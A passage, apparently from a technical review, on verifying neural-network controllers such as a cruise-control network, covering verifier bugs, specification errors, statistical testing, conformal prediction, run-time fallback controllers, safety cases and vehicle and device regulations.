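An exact verifier for an integer network translates every multiplication, addition and rounding step into logic gates, with a true-or-false variable for each bit. A SAT solver then determines whether any input violates the property. The result holds exactly for any chip that performs the same integer operations.

The translation into logic gates can be very large. An 8-bit multiplier takes about 300 gates, and the cruise control network has 1,720 weights, so its multiplications alone need about half a million gates. The real-number version of the problem has only 100 ReLUs. The tool can remove many of the gates because the weights are fixed, but the translation also removes the linear structure that makes bound propagation fast.

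If a network has few possible inputs, a program can check them all. In the cruise control problem, the set speed and time gap never change, so 8-bit readings for the other three inputs give 2²⁴ (16.8 million) possible inputs. At a million per second, checking them all takes 17 seconds. However, an 8-bit distance reading that covers up to 255 metres is accurate only to the nearest metre. With 16-bit readings, the same check would take about nine years.

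The repairable controllers that Kresse and colleagues used also have a finite number of cases, one for each cell of the state space. Each of their lookup tables has six yes-or-no inputs and takes 64 bits. FPGAs, which are chips with reprogrammable logic, have such tables built in. The controllers need no floating-point multiplication, so the verifier can analyse the same circuit that runs on the chip.

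The analysis still relies on two assumptions about the rest of the closed loop: that the controller acts at fixed intervals and that it knows which cell the system is in. If a sensor error could put the system in a neighbouring cell, the verifier must also consider that cell's command.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. In the 2023 network competition, Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these proofs were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample in that benchmark, so the competition's usual cross-check could not expose the error.

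Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark with planted counterexamples. They trained small networks to misclassify one chosen point near the edge of each allowed region but correctly classify every nearby point that a standard search tried. They kept only the planted points that much stronger searches also missed, which left 206 in 26 networks. They also included ordinary problems so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

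The benchmark exposed false proofs from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, but none from PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library, auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, an operation that replaces each patch of an image with its mean. If a patch did not start where the previous one ended, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers have since fixed the bug, but nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors.

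On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly verified all nine false properties. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, and agreement between tools that share code is weak evidence that a property holds. CROWN-Reach, one of the tools that proved the cruise control property, also uses auto_LiRPA.

The competition now includes a benchmark with planted counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues describe how every property in the 2025 version was false, so a tool could avoid mistakes on it by never answering "proved". The 2026 version has 60 problems, and several tools proved 14 of them. SAT ReLU, a benchmark that encodes logical formulas as networks, tests both kinds of answer because its designer generated 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones.

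### Stricter rules for counterexamples

Deciding whether a counterexample is valid also involves rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the specification's limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem, because a property can hold within the exact limits and fail within slightly wider ones. Two tools could then correctly give opposite answers.

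In SAT ReLU, for example, every input of a valid counterexample must be exactly 0 or 1. If one input is 0.99999 instead of 1, the output that should be 0 is 0.00001. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers recompute the outputs with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime. If those outputs also satisfy the specification exactly, the counterexample overrules another tool's proof. If they are off by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the recomputed outputs contain rounding errors, so borderline cases can still depend on the software.

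A tool can be penalized in the competition without having produced a false proof. Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer reports that a late bug had made its counterexamples invalid.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Some verifiers make their proofs checkable, as counterexamples already are, by writing a certificate that lists each case they covered and why it contains no violation. A much smaller program can then check the certificate.

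For the small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1 and the requirement y ≤ 1.5, a certificate needs two cases:

- If x ≥ 0, then y = x. A violation would need y > 1.5, but x ≤ 1, so 1.5 < y = x ≤ 1, which is impossible.
- If x ≤ 0, then y = −x. A violation would need y > 1.5, but −x ≤ 1, so 1.5 < y = −x ≤ 1, which is also impossible.

In larger problems, the certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality, chosen so that the weighted sum is a contradiction such as 1.5 < 1. Such multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker multiplies and adds exact fractions, and confirms that the cases together cover every input. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, so a GPU can search for them with rounded arithmetic. The proof still applies only to the network in exact arithmetic, and a certificate for a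 device's rounded arithmetic would have to account for the rounding.

Certificates can also become very large. At 100 bytes each, the 2.7 billion cases in the proof for the eight-variable quadrotor would take up 270 gigabytes. Zhou and colleagues also report that each proof-producing method they reviewed works with only one verifier. The organisers of the network competition describe mandatory certificates for proofs as a longer-term goal, and in 2026 they still accepted a one-word answer instead.

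## How do we know that the specification and its assumptions are right?

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a specification and a model, but not that either matches the real world. In the cruise control problem, people chose the distance formula, the lead car's assumed behaviour and the equations of motion. If any of these is wrong, the car can crash even though the proof is valid.

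### Missing properties, missing events and wrong equations

The property may leave out something people wanted. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system in which language models write programs and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On 100 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty, the system produced 52 verified solutions. When its developers translated these into Python and ran the contest's tests, six passed, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. Python is slow, which may explain some of the timeouts, but the proofs set no limit on running time. The cruise control requirement also leaves something out. It sets a minimum distance but no maximum, so a car that stops in the middle of a motorway satisfies it.

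The environment assumption may exclude something that happens in practice. The VerticalCAS proof covered pilots who respond immediately, and it failed once pilots could take up to three seconds. In the cruise control problem, the lead car slows at about 2 m/s². A real car on a dry road can brake at 8 m/s², which would stop it from 32 m/s within 64 metres. An ego car that never brakes harder than 3 m/s² needs 150 metres to stop from 30 m/s. It would therefore have to start at least 86 metres behind the lead car to avoid a collision, but the smallest starting gap is 79 metres.

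The plant equations may also be wrong, as with the cruise control network that kept its distance in a model without air drag but failed in one with drag. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) applies the stopping condition from the earlier KeYmaera X example, d ≥ v²/(2b), to a car approaching a stop sign. Suppose the proof assumes a braking strength b of 5, and the car brakes at the last permitted moment, when it is 10 metres from the sign and travelling at 10 metres per second.

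| What the model missed | Actual braking (m/s²) | Speed at the sign (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| A payload that adds a quarter to the car's mass | 4 | 4.5 |
| Brakes that have lost 40% of their force | 3 | 6.3 |
| Ice | 1 | 8.9 |

A short time limit can hide such an error. As calculated earlier, an ego car that holds its speed first gets too close after about 6.6 seconds. The proof covers only 5 seconds, so a car with no brakes could meet the cruise control requirement. The proof is therefore no evidence that the model describes the brakes correctly.

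### Three assumptions behind the methods

Fulton and colleagues found that verification methods for cyber-physical systems rely on three assumptions:

1. The system knows the positions and speeds of all relevant objects, at least within some error.
2. The designer knows how every agent makes decisions. The model may allow an agent several actions, but it must include every action the agent might take.
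3. The designer's equations predict the effects of those actions accurately enough.

A 2011 proof about adaptive cruise control illustrates the usual approach. It models cars by their positions and velocities and shows that all cars on the road stay safely apart indefinitely.

Researchers have since weakened the first assumption by replacing the known state with a set of possible states, as in perception contracts, but the size of that set still comes from tests. Fulton and colleagues' own system, FOSSIL, locates objects by comparing parts of an image with stored pictures and blocks unsafe actions. They tried it on the Atari game Road Runner, where a car always looks the same.

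Analyses have relaxed the second assumption from one known behaviour to a range of behaviours, such as the pilot's possible accelerations in the VerticalCAS analysis. Someone still has to set the limits of that range. The 2026 cruise control problem still allows the lead car only one behaviour.

For the third, verifiers now accept disturbances and learned plant models with a known error. A symbolic proof can cover every braking strength, but the controller must still use the right one. Fulton and colleagues also ran what they describe as exploratory experiments with a version of FOSSIL that started out knowing only which actions were available and learned their effects. It arrived at much better safety constraints than those derived from prior modelling assumptions.

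### Checking requirements before proving them

We can detect some faults in a specification before verifying a controller. For example, a solver can search for a single run that satisfies all the requirements. If no such run exists, the requirements contradict each other.

Requirements can also be consistent but impossible to guarantee. A car following a gentle driver can both "keep the required distance" and "never brake harder than 3", but no controller can guarantee both if the lead car may brake at 8. Engineers call requirements realizable if some controller can meet them in every permitted environment. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes FRET, a tool that supports this check. Users write requirements in a restricted form of English, and FRET translates them into temporal logic.

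A requirement can also hold trivially. Take "whenever the gap is too small, the command is at most −3":

□[0,5] (close → c ≤ −3)

In the cruise control problem, the gap never gets too small, so the formula is true whatever the network would do if it did. The usual test is to replace the braking requirement with "false". If the verifier can still prove the formula, its trigger never occurs and the proof gives no information about braking.

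When nobody has written a requirement down, engineers can mine one from recorded behaviour. They choose a template with an unknown number, such as d ≥ 10 + h·v, and find the strictest value that fits every recorded run. In the invented run used earlier to explain margins, the time gap h comes out at about 1.5 seconds, because at one moment the gap was 51 metres and the speed 27 metres per second. If the records include a driver who follows at 0.6 seconds, the mined requirement permits that too. Because mining describes what people did, it is better suited to finding facts about the environment, such as how hard lead cars have braked, than to setting requirements.

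### One proof for many environments

An engineer can treat the environment as an unknown instead of fixing it. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues do this in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* for a drone that flies across a three-dimensional grid by fixed rules. It heads for its destination, climbs over obstacles and sidesteps no-fly zones. They use an SMT solver to search for a permitted arrangement of obstacles and zones that leads to a run that breaks the rules, exhausts the battery or fails to land in time. If the solver finds one, it returns the arrangement and the flight path. If it shows that none exists, the mission succeeds in every arrangement within the bounds.

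There are far too many arrangements to simulate. In the ranges the study calls safe, each obstacle has 25,947 possible positions and sizes and each no-fly zone has 8,649, so two of each give about 5 × 10¹⁶ combinations. On a grid with 100 cells per side, the solver proved all 3,643 queries in the safe ranges and found violations in all 3,526 queries in ranges labelled risky. No query took more than 10 seconds.

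These results are less surprising than they look, because Ul Ain and colleagues placed the safe ranges away from the drone's normal route and the risky ranges on or near it. In the proved case they describe, the route never passes row 28 and no obstacle or zone starts before row 38. Environments between these extremes would be a better test.

The model also has simplifications that could matter in flight. It checks the drone's position only at grid points. It assumes that obstacles never move, so the proof doesn't cover a moving crane or a second drone. It also assumes that every move uses the same amount of charge, although climbing takes more energy than level flight.

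### Measuring and monitoring model error

Engineers can measure how far a real machine departs from its equations and give the verifier that error as a disturbance. Suppose they test a car at every whole number of m/s from 20 to 35, and its acceleration never differs from the model's by more than 0.1 m/s². If they also know that this error changes by at most 0.04 m/s² for each 1 m/s change in speed, it is at most 0.12 m/s² anywhere in the range. Over 5 seconds, an uncorrected error of that size changes the car's position by 1.5 metres and its speed by 0.6 m/s, which together use up about 2.3 metres of the cruise control margin.

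The measurements cover only the conditions of the test. If the engineers drove on dry asphalt, the 0.12 figure does not apply to ice. They also need the limit on how fast the error changes to guarantee anything between the tested speeds.

Fulton and colleagues therefore want systems to check their modelling assumptions while they run. In the cruise control model, a car given a command of −3 should be slowing at about 2.6 metres per second squared after one second. If it is slowing at only 1, the equations no longer describe it. The same check could detect a lead car that brakes harder than the model allows. Both warnings arrive after the assumption has failed, so they help only if the car still has room to react.

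### Specifications and proofs written by language models

Language models now draft both specifications and proofs, and they have improved faster at proofs. VeriContest is a benchmark of 1,007 Rust programming problems. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote an accepted proof on the first attempt for 13.95% of the problems when given the specification and the code. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems derived from the problems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The two results are not directly comparable because Opus could revise its proofs and worked in a different proof language, Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports an earlier rise, from about 68% to 89%, on the simpler task of restoring missing hints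 in Dafny proofs.

GPT-5.5 scored 48.31% at writing the specifications from plain English. Requirements for machines can be harder to translate, because ordinary sentences are vague about time. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic facts, such as "GPS is restored", but combined them into a correct formula only 49 times. Accuracy reached 88.4% when a language model broke each sentence into a tree and fixed rules turned the tree into a formula.

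One of the mistranslated requirements is that a navigation system average the angles from two modules "unless" it switches to a single module or GPS returns. GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple "and not". The reference answer uses "until", which is arguably wrong too, because "until" requires one of those two events to happen eventually. A flight on which both modules keep working and GPS never returns would violate the formula but not the original requirement.

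Errors in reference specifications are common. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark's 161 human-written specifications and found 80 arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators accepted all 80 findings. Over several runs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote arguably valid specifications for 159 of the 161 problems, although this figure rests mainly on the judgement of AI agents. The benchmark accepts a specification only if it is proved equivalent to the reference, so it rejects many good ones. It would also accept a contradictory specification if the reference were contradictory, because two specifications that nothing can satisfy are equivalent.

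A correct proof cannot reveal a mistranslation. Suppose a language model turns "keep the required distance for 5 seconds" into

◇[0,5] (d − 10 − 1.4v ≥ 0)

which uses "eventually" instead of "always". Every allowed start has at least 26.7 metres to spare, so the formula is already true at time 0. A verifier would correctly prove it for any network, including one that rams the lead car.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give a similar example in which a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes. They also tested an earlier method of generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal statement about their result. Only 1.9% referred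 to a separately written specification. Their own system requires every program to refer to one, yet 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests on two benchmarks. Faulty translation or faulty tests may account for some of these failures.

Examples with known answers catch many mistranslations. A person records some good runs and some crashes, and the formula must accept the good runs and reject the crashes. The "eventually" formula above would fail this test because it would accept a crash. Serbanuta and colleagues used such tests to validate 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications. The tests could not settle the other 349, so AI agents reviewed them, in some cases checking only a sample. Newcomb and Ochoa instead have the model explain which words led to which part of the formula, so that people without training in logic can check it. They also measure how often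 five attempts produce the same formula, but a model can get a perfect score by making the same mistake all five times.

### Can a proof guarantee anything about the physical world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems in general. Each guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and holds relative to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about physical behaviour cannot be achieved in the near term.

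Both sides accept that proofs are about symbols. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers verified its landing software. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, and by one analysis software and programming failures make up only about a fifth of the risk to a Mars mission. The cruise control proof is limited in the same way, since it concerns two equations and a network.

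Researchers disagree about whether anyone can model the world well enough for formal verification. Dickson argues that no model can predict what a new virus would do to a human body, since a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk, makes the same objection about biology but supports the use of verified software. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model needs only enough detail for the property in question, and that it can represent people by a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what they will do.

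A proof about cruise control doesn't need a model of the lead driver's mind, because tyres limit braking to about 10 metres per second squared on a dry road. The lead car therefore travels at least 51 metres before it stops. If the ego car starts to brake within a second and slows at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 86 metres to stop. With a starting gap of 79 metres, it stops at least 44 metres behind the lead car, whatever that driver does. But if there is ice under the ego car only, it needs 480 metres to stop. And if another car can cut in 15 metres ahead and brake hard, no controller can guarantee safety at this speed. The proof has to assume that neither event happens, so it cannot show that the car never crashes.

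Dickson's next objection is that nobody can measure the starting state precisely enough. This is convincing for a brain, since a map of just one millionth of a brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. But cruise control needs only five numbers, which sensors can measure within known errors. The friction of the road ahead is harder to measure before the wheels reach it, though.

In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a proponent of formal verification, replied that physicists already have complete laws for everyday phenomena and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Another commenter objected that engineers rarely derive their models from those laws and rely on measurements instead. Cruise control supports the objection, because its equations contain a response rate and a drag coefficient that an engineer would get by testing a car. Omohundro's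 point about design is stronger, because a controller that always keeps enough room to stop is much easier to verify than one that doesn't.

Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications. The 2026 results support the prediction about proofs. Language models have become useful for specifications too, at least for small programs, but none of these results shows that they can model friction or traffic.

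Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone does not rule out useful proofs, since checking a ReLU network is also NP-complete and tools do it routinely.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This argument does not help with cars, which can kill people without any accurate model of the road. They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In the cruise control problem, an engineer can read the line that sets the lead car's braking to a fixed value and see at once that it is unrealistic,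 whereas a record of a million safe test miles does not list the assumptions behind it.

Their remaining answer is to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For cruise control with ε = 0.001, this gives 95% over the 50 control periods, but practically zero over an hour, or 36,000 periods. To limit the risk to one in a million per hour, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Showing this from data alone would take roughly 3 million hours of driving without a model error, as much driving as it would take to test the car directly for crashes.

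The formula is pessimistic, because most model errors do not cause a crash. The data would also remain useful for longer than ordinary test results. Fulton and colleagues point out that a purely statistical safety case has to start again after even a slight modification. When engineers retrain the network, they have to redo only the proof, because measurements of brakes, roads and other drivers stay valid as long as the new network drives in similar conditions.

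## How are proofs combined with tests, statistics and run-time checks?

The cruise control proof depends on facts that cannot be proved, such as how large the distance sensor's error can be and how hard other drivers brake. Engineers get those facts from tests. They can also check the proof's assumptions while the car is driving and let a simpler controller take over when an assumption fails.

### How many tests does a failure rate need?

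Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some rate p₀, engineers need so many successful runs that a system failing at rate p₀ would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀) ≈ 3/p₀

Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a claim of below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. If one test fails, the first claim needs about 4,740 tests in total.

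Regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to occur at most about once per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Simulation is faster, but it measures the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in flight.

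The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. Three thousand runs on one road on a sunny afternoon are not such a sample. The claim also doesn't hold if a team tests many networks and picks one because it passed. If a team tries twenty networks that all fail once in a thousand runs, it should expect one of them to pass 3,000 tests by luck.

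Software engineers usually measure their tests' coverage, which is how much of the program the tests have exercised. This measure doesn't work for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

A proof can reduce the number of tests a great deal. Suppose it shows that the car never crashes while its assumptions hold. A crash then requires an assumption to fail first, so

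P(crash) = P(assumption fails) × P(crash, given that it fails)

If tests show that both factors are below one in a thousand, their product is below one in a million. Showing this takes about 3,700 successful tests per factor at 97.5% confidence, which gives 95% confidence for both together. The total is about 7,400 tests instead of 3 million. But half of them must take place in conditions where an assumption has failed, such as ice or a blinded camera, and the mix of conditions must match how often each really occurs. Engineers have to stage these tests, and choosing them is partly guesswork. The proof must also hold for the real car, not just the model.

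For some networks, a proof can replace statistics. A talk hosted by MathWorks, a software company, presents a method from Collins Aerospace for networks that approximate a function of a few inputs with known limits. The method divides the input space into regions and uses a verifier to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point in each region. It can then repeat this with finer regions. The resulting error limit also covers inputs that were not in the training data and needs no confidence level. The method requires a precise statement of the right answer at every point. This is available when a network replaces a table or an older algorithm, but not when it detects pedestrians.

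### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit for the next one. Suppose a network estimates distances from camera images, and engineers measure its error on 99 calibration images not used in training. For 90% coverage, they take the 90th smallest error, say 1.8 metres, as the limit for the next image.

The argument is short. Together with the next image there are 100 errors. If all 100 images come from the same conditions, in no particular order, the new error is equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90%. With n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate α, the rule is to take the kth smallest error, where

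k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The method does not depend on how the network works or how the errors are distributed, so it suits networks that nobody can analyse. However, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99 images, the true coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%.

High coverage again takes a lot of data. A limit that holds 99.9% of the time needs at least 999 calibration cases, and one that fails once in a billion cases needs about a billion.

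A controller also uses many estimates in a row, and a 90% limit on each of 50 estimates guarantees very little about all 50. Engineers can instead treat a whole run as one case. They record 99 runs, note the largest error in each, and take the 90th smallest of those as the limit. Every estimate in a new run then stays within this limit with a probability of at least 90%. A reachability tool can include errors up to that size as a disturbance, and if the proof succeeds, the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 90%. The remaining 10% of runs have no guarantee, though most would probably be harmless.

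The method fails when conditions change. Suppose errors in clear weather are spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres, which gives a limit of 1.8 metres. If fog spreads them evenly between 0 and 4 metres, the same limit covers only 45% of images, and the calculation does not detect the drop. Including foggy images in the calibration set may help little, because the limit only has to cover 90% of all images. If one image in ten is foggy, a limit that covers 95% of clear images and 45% of foggy ones still meets that target. Zheng and colleagues point to limits that vary with the state of the system, which handle the differences that engineers anticipated. Retraining the controller also changes the conditions, because when a car drives differently, its camera records different images.

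### Searching for failures with the margin

Random tests are a slow way to find rare failures. Search-based testing, which control engineers call falsification, looks for them deliberately by trying to make the margin of a temporal-logic formula negative:

1. Describe a run by a few numbers, such as the starting speeds and the lead car's braking in each half-second.
2. Simulate the run and compute its margin.
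3. Let an optimizer choose new numbers that seem likely to lower the margin.
4. Stop when the margin is negative, or when time runs out.

In one example, two cars travel at 30 metres per second, 60 metres apart. The lead car brakes at a constant rate. The ego car holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 3 m/s². The usual requirement is a gap of at least 10 + 1.4v for 5 seconds.

| Lead car's braking (m/s²) | Margin (m) | Time of the smallest margin |
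|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 1 s |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1 s |
| 3.5 | 5.1 | 5 s |
| 3.8 | 1.3 | 5 s |
| 4 | −1.2 | 5 s |

The margin falls at every step, so the optimizer keeps increasing the braking and finds a violation on the fifth simulation. A pass-or-fail test would have returned "pass" four times, with no hint about where to look next. Breach and S-TaLiRo, two well-known tools for this kind of search, come from groups that included Donzé and Fainekos, who helped to define the margin. These tools need only a simulator, so the network can be any size.

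When the search finds nothing, the system may still be unsafe. The margin can guide the optimizer to a failure only if it shrinks as the failure gets closer. Suppose a network accelerates by mistake only in a region that takes up a thousandth of the range of each of four starting quantities. That region is one part in a trillion of the starting set, and if the margin is flat around it, the search is no better than random sampling. The 206 planted counterexamples described earlier, which strong searches missed, show that networks can have such flaws. A search can also neglect one of two requirements joined by "and", because the margin of the combined formula is the smaller of their two margins. It may work only on a speed limit with a margin of 0.5 and ignore a distance requirement with a margin of 3.

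No formula converts a search that finds no failures into a failure probability either. The 3/p₀ formula requires a random sample, and an optimizer doesn't select its runs at random. A million simulations without a failure are still good evidence that failures are hard to find.

Falsification therefore works best alongside a verifier. A counterexample shows that a property does not hold, so there is no need to attempt a proof. In the design of Zheng and colleagues, formal constraints also guide the choice of tests.

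### A simple controller that can take over

In run-time assurance, a system uses its learned controller most of the time but keeps a trusted one in reserve. The classic example is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. It has four parts: the learned controller, a simple fallback controller, a monitor that watches the state, and a switch.

The proof uses an invariant set S that contains no unsafe state. With f for the next state, u for the learned controller's command and w for any allowed disturbance, engineers must prove two statements:

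- If x is in S, then f(x, fallback(x), w) is in S.
- If the monitor lets u through in state x, then f(x, u, w) is in S.

Whichever controller acts, the system stays in S, and the same argument applies at the next step. Neither statement depends on how the learned controller computes u, so the guarantee holds even if that controller has billions of parameters or is wrong. But the monitor's code must be correct and finish within the control period, and a crash in the learned controller's software must not stop the monitor.

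The stopping condition from the earlier KeYmaera X example can serve as the switching rule: a car approaching a stationary obstacle may accelerate for another control period only if it could still brake in time afterwards. In this hand-worked example, the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² and the rule is checked every 0.1 seconds. The car starts 40 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and its faulty learned controller always accelerates at 2 m/s². The check last passes at 1.7 seconds. At 1.8 seconds, the car is 18.76 metres from the obstacle and moving at 13.6 m/s. The check fails, the fallback controller brakes, and the car stops after another 18.5 metres, about 26 centimetres from the obstacle.

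If the distance sensor reads 2 metres too much, the check at 1.8 seconds passes, the fallback starts a tenth of a second later, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4 metres per second. Subtracting 2 metres from every reading restores the guarantee if the error never exceeds 2 metres. The monitor therefore needs the same bound on sensor error as the proofs about perception, and that bound is no easier to obtain here.

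The other main drawback is needless switching. The test above assumed that the fallback could brake at 5 m/s². On a dry road where the car could brake at 8 m/s², it could have waited another 7 metres, so the monitor would also interrupt a good controller that would have braked a little later and harder. Allowing for worse conditions makes needless switching much more common. With the lead car and reaction time used earlier, a monitor that always allowed for ice under the ego car but not the lead car would require a gap of about 430 metres, and the learned controller would hardly ever drive.

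A safety filter interferes less than Simplex because it picks the command closest to u that keeps the next state in S. With the car at 10 m/s and 11.2 metres from the obstacle, a request to accelerate at 2 m/s² is slightly too much. Simplex would brake at 5 m/s², whereas a filter would allow an acceleration of 0.97 m/s². At 10.5 metres, the filter would brake at about 2.5 m/s². A shield does the same for controllers that choose from a list of actions. It removes every action that could lead out of S and lets the controller choose among the rest. Both will act too late if S includes states from which no action can prevent a failure.

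The best-known system of this kind in service is the automatic ground collision avoidance system that US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried since 2014 to guard against human error. It compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. This requires no proof about how the pilot will behave. The system has saved more than ten pilots, typically after they blacked out or lost track of where the ground was.

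The evidence for learned components comes mostly from simulation. For example, Miao and colleagues' method for correcting camera estimates at run time prevented most but not all of the violations in its simulated tests.

Sometimes there is no safe fallback. Stopping a car on a motorway is dangerous, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which makes air taxis, told a panel that only three functions in the company's autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Durand wants guardrails around them that detect a fault, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode. All three are perception functions, so the fallback needs another way to locate the aircraft and the obstacles.

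### Safety cases

A safety case puts all this evidence into one argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on evidence. For cruise control it might look like this:

```
Cruise control very rarely causes a rear-end collision
(motorways, dry or wet, 60 to 130 km/h)
|
+-- A. Keeping the required distance prevents collisions
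|      Evidence: braking calculations, expert review
|
+-- B. The car in the model keeps that distance
|      Evidence: reachability proof, invariant for longer drives
|
+-- C. The real car behaves like the model
|      Evidence: proof that the compressed network stays close
|      to the verified one, measured delays, brake tests
|
+-- D. The assumptions nearly always hold
|      Evidence: conformal limit on distance errors,
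|      recordings of how hard other drivers brake
|
+-- E. If an assumption fails, the car still brakes in time
       Evidence: proof of the switching rule and fallback,
       falsification, staged faults on a test track
```

For the competition's cruise control problem, only claim B has any evidence, and that evidence covers only 5 seconds and a lead car that brakes in one particular way. Claim A is false as stated, because a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s² can cause a crash unless the ego car also brakes hard, even if the ego car was at the required distance when the braking began.

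The tree makes it easier to see where more work would help. Suppose an assumption fails once in 1,000 hours and the fallback misses one in 1,000 of those failures. That gives one collision in a million hours, and a stronger proof of claim B would not reduce that rate. Doubt about the argument itself also raises the estimate. If there is a 1% chance that claim C is wrong, for example because of a bug in the compression, and the car would then crash once in 10,000 hours, this adds another collision per million hours.

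A safety case can also be flawed. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in flight and its crew of 14 died. A public review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. Arguing for a conclusion one already believes is a poor way to find faults, so someone who did not write the safety case should try to refute it.

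In a 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues work through such an argument for a system that uses AI to help align an aircraft with a runway. They organise it around three "Overarching Properties", an alternative to long lists of required activities. Intent means that the written requirements capture what people want, correctness means that the system meets them, and innocuity means that anything else the system does is harmless. A formal proof mainly supports correctness. Innocuity is awkward to apply to a neural network because nobody can point to the part that does something extra.

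### What the rules for cars and connected devices accept

For road vehicles, the main document about AI is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full standard, and its guidance is not legally binding. A manufacturer following it derives safety requirements for the AI component, manages the training data, tests the component, monitors it in use, and presents an assurance argument much like the tree above. Formal verification can contribute evidence, but the specification does not require proofs about a network.

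It works alongside two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken chip or a software bug, and recommends formal verification as one method for the more critical software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system doesn't perform well enough, as when a camera system fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun. Most failures of learned components are of this second kind.

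The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products such as smart locks, cameras and thermostats. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 and include a risk assessment, protection against unauthorised access, and security updates. Manufacturers may assess compliance themselves for most products. The act excludes cars, certified aircraft equipment and medical devices because they have their own rules.

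The act covers security but does not require devices to behave sensibly together. The smart home described earlier, which locked the front door on a sleeping person during a fire, could meet every requirement because no attacker was involved. The act also requires makers to supply updates, so they will keep changing devices after any proof about them is complete.

### What aviation accepts

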